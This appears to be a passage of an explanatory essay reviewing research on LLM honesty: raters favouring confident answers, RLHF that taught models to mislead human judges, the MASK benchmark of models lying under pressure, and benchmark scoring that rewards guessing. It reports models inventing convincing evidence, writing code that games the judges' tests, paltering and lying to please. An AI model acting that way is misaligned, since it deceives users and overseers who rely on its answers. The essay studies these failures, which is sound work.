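For the first experiment, the researchers collected 900 outputs: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models or taken from existing human texts. One group of crowd workers checked each output for ten types of error:

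- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting or length instructions
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The four types without an effect each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much people mind them.

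The low weight for factual errors may mean that people care less about facts than about getting an answer, or that they didn't notice the errors. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of it, because false claims are harder to spot than refusals. Agreement among the error checkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Noisy error labels also make the estimated effect of an error smaller than it really is.

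To check the workers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed an output next to the wrong prompt, and workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these outputs as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. They seem to have decided that an output was bad and then found faults to support that judgment.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer authoritatively or uncertainly, or in complex or simple language, which produced 1,500 outputs. Crowd workers again rated quality and marked errors, while a third group rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate how many errors the crowd had missed.

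Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers found more. Complex language did not noticeably change how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

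Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality, but better answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that an assertive tone raises scores. Manipulating the tone gives better evidence of an effect, but the instructions to sound uncertain also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the comparison of errors, so the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier prompts.

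The "experts" were the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Labels from outside fact-checkers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would have been more convincing.

Raters' trust in assertive answers would do little harm if models sounded assertive only when they were right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested this with newer models and found that they used hedges such as "I think" or "probably" in only 24.7% of wrong answers, and in 11.1% of right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a reader judging by tone alone would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

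Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a good reason to check an answer. But a user who checked only hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. When questions left out necessary context, only 27 of 471 answers included the model's assumptions or a note that something was missing.

### Training on approval

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training makes models favor confident answers because people do. Hosking and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this. Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same perceived quality, which they suspect was due to Llama's more intensive preference training. However, the two models differed in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

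Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes and one from people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs tend to try only a few simple cases.

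Thirty-five people then judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how much more often they approved answers after training, and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
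| Stories, arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the judges' own tests. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

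A later attempt to reproduce the work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the story results. The original code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so the model in training couldn't have worked out the right answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the story. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

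A reward model that isn't given the story is like an English-only rater judging a translation from German without a reference. It can reward an argument for sounding good, but not for being faithful to the text.

Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and its reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text.

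Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They say that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But a rushed rater can still look up a quotation in the story, which the reward model could not do.

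Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they retrained only the version with arena votes. They found cut-off text in about a third of the programming prompts too, but didn't test how much that mattered. So Wen's trained models probably fooled the people who judged them, but the story experiment is weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. Both groups agree that training on approval can reward misleading people, as user ratings probably did when they made GPT-4o more flattering.

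Misleading true statements may be an even better way to win approval, because a rater who checks each claim finds nothing false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured this tactic, called paltering, before and after preference training, along with empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, and all four kinds of misleading language were substantially more common on Marketplace, one of the paper's benchmarks.

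### Comparing statements with beliefs

Raters can't tell what a model believes from a single answer, so Ren and colleagues collect several. Each of the 1,500 examples in their MASK benchmark concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone the true figure would embarrass. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.

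A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers agree with one another but the statement under pressure contradicts them, the example counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the tested model has no belief to contradict. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, so an honest mistake lowers a model's accuracy score but not its honesty score.

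Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60 respectively. A test of factual knowledge would therefore have been a poor substitute for a test of honesty, although developers have sometimes presented one as the other.

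The negative correlation between model size and honesty may partly come from how MASK calculates its scores. A model with no consistent beliefs can't lie, and smaller models are less consistent, which inflates their honesty scores. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of the score gave weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with size, but not that it gets worse.

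Evasion causes a similar difficulty, because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Suppose two models each lie on 30 of 100 prompts. The first tells the truth on the remaining 70, while the second tells the truth on 10 and evades 60. Both score 70%. A reader commenting on *The MASK Benchmark* suggested counting only truthful answers and lies, which would give the first model 70% and the second 25%. Evasion isn't clearly dishonest, so it seems best to report the shares of truthful answers, lies and evasions separately.

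MASK also mixes lying to the user with helping the user deceive others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A model that writes a false press release on request may do a lot of harm, but it doesn't deceive the person who asked for it. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will tell her the truth should look at each kind of prompt separately.

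Ren and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human labels on a sample of 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This agreement supports the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model had known it was lying, since it could have noticed the error only when it reread the statement.

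The problem seems to persist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment using MASK's method in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. Neither greater size nor better reasoning guaranteed honesty, and models of similar size and accuracy differed a good deal in honesty. This difference is encouraging because it suggests that developers' training choices affect how honest a model is.

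### When guessing pays

MASK needs several conversations to detect one lie. Bluffing is easier to discourage, because bluffs are often wrong and a scoring rule can penalize wrong answers.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above 0 only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer loses 5 points, as a major translation error does under MQM, the threshold is 5/6, so an assistant should answer only if it is more than about 83% sure. If a wrong answer loses no points, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

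Suppose an assistant knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table compares guessing with declining to answer.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −80 |
| Decline when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why assistants still state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide such an answer could still rank below a passable one that contained made-up facts. A developer who wants to top these leaderboards therefore has to train a model to guess when it is unsure.

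The argument also explains why models don't know some answers. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a language model can't infer a date that was missing from its initial training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model produces errors at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, when half the statements in the test are valid. In particular, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but the benchmarks penalise that.

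They propose stating in each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This penalty is the formula above in reverse. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3 (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 0.9 means 9. Researchers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

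Some newer benchmarks at least show how often a model declines. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly, or 55.7% of the total. A model that answered every question and got 57% right would have higher raw accuracy, despite making about 43 errors per hundred questions instead of 31. If 5 points were deducted for each error, GPT-5 would score about −100 per hundred questions, far worse than if it had declined them all. It might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

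Human preferences can reward guessing even more than these benchmarks do. If declining loses d points instead of 0, answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is greater than (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 5 and d = 2, the threshold falls from 5/6 to 1/2. If declining loses as many points as an error, the assistant should always answer. In Hosking's data, refusals lowered ratings more than factual errors did. Those refusals weren't all admissions of ignorance, but training an assistant on such ratings would do little to encourage it to say "I don't know".

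Translation systems are in a similar position. Under MQM, omitting an important phrase can be a major error, just as mistranslating it can, so a system that can't interpret the phrase scores no worse by guessing than by leaving it out. Translation researchers have therefore had little reason to develop scoring rules that reward signaling uncertainty.

One good objection to the proposal is that a company that chooses its own training rewards can already penalise errors, even if public benchmarks don't. The 2025 paper has four authors, three of whom work at such a company, OpenAI. Leaderboards might make it reluctant to penalise errors, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

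The right penalty also depends on the user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that training with a fixed penalty builds in a single attitude to risk. Someone doing a pub quiz wants the assistant's best guess, while someone asking about a drug dose may prefer no answer to one that is 80% likely to be right. Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt would solve this in principle, but models trained that way in an earlier attempt didn't behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a training method meant to fix this. Even if it works, few users will type in a threshold, so the assistant will usually have to infer one from the question.

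The rule also assumes that each answer is simply right, wrong or withheld, which Kalai and colleagues admit is too simple. A long answer can contain twenty claims, and declining to give it because one is doubtful would withhold the other nineteen too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the choice to individual claims instead. The assistant gives its full answer, and the interface highlights the claims the assistant is unsure of. Someone planning a trip to the castle would get its history and directions, with the Monday opening highlighted for her to check before she leaves.
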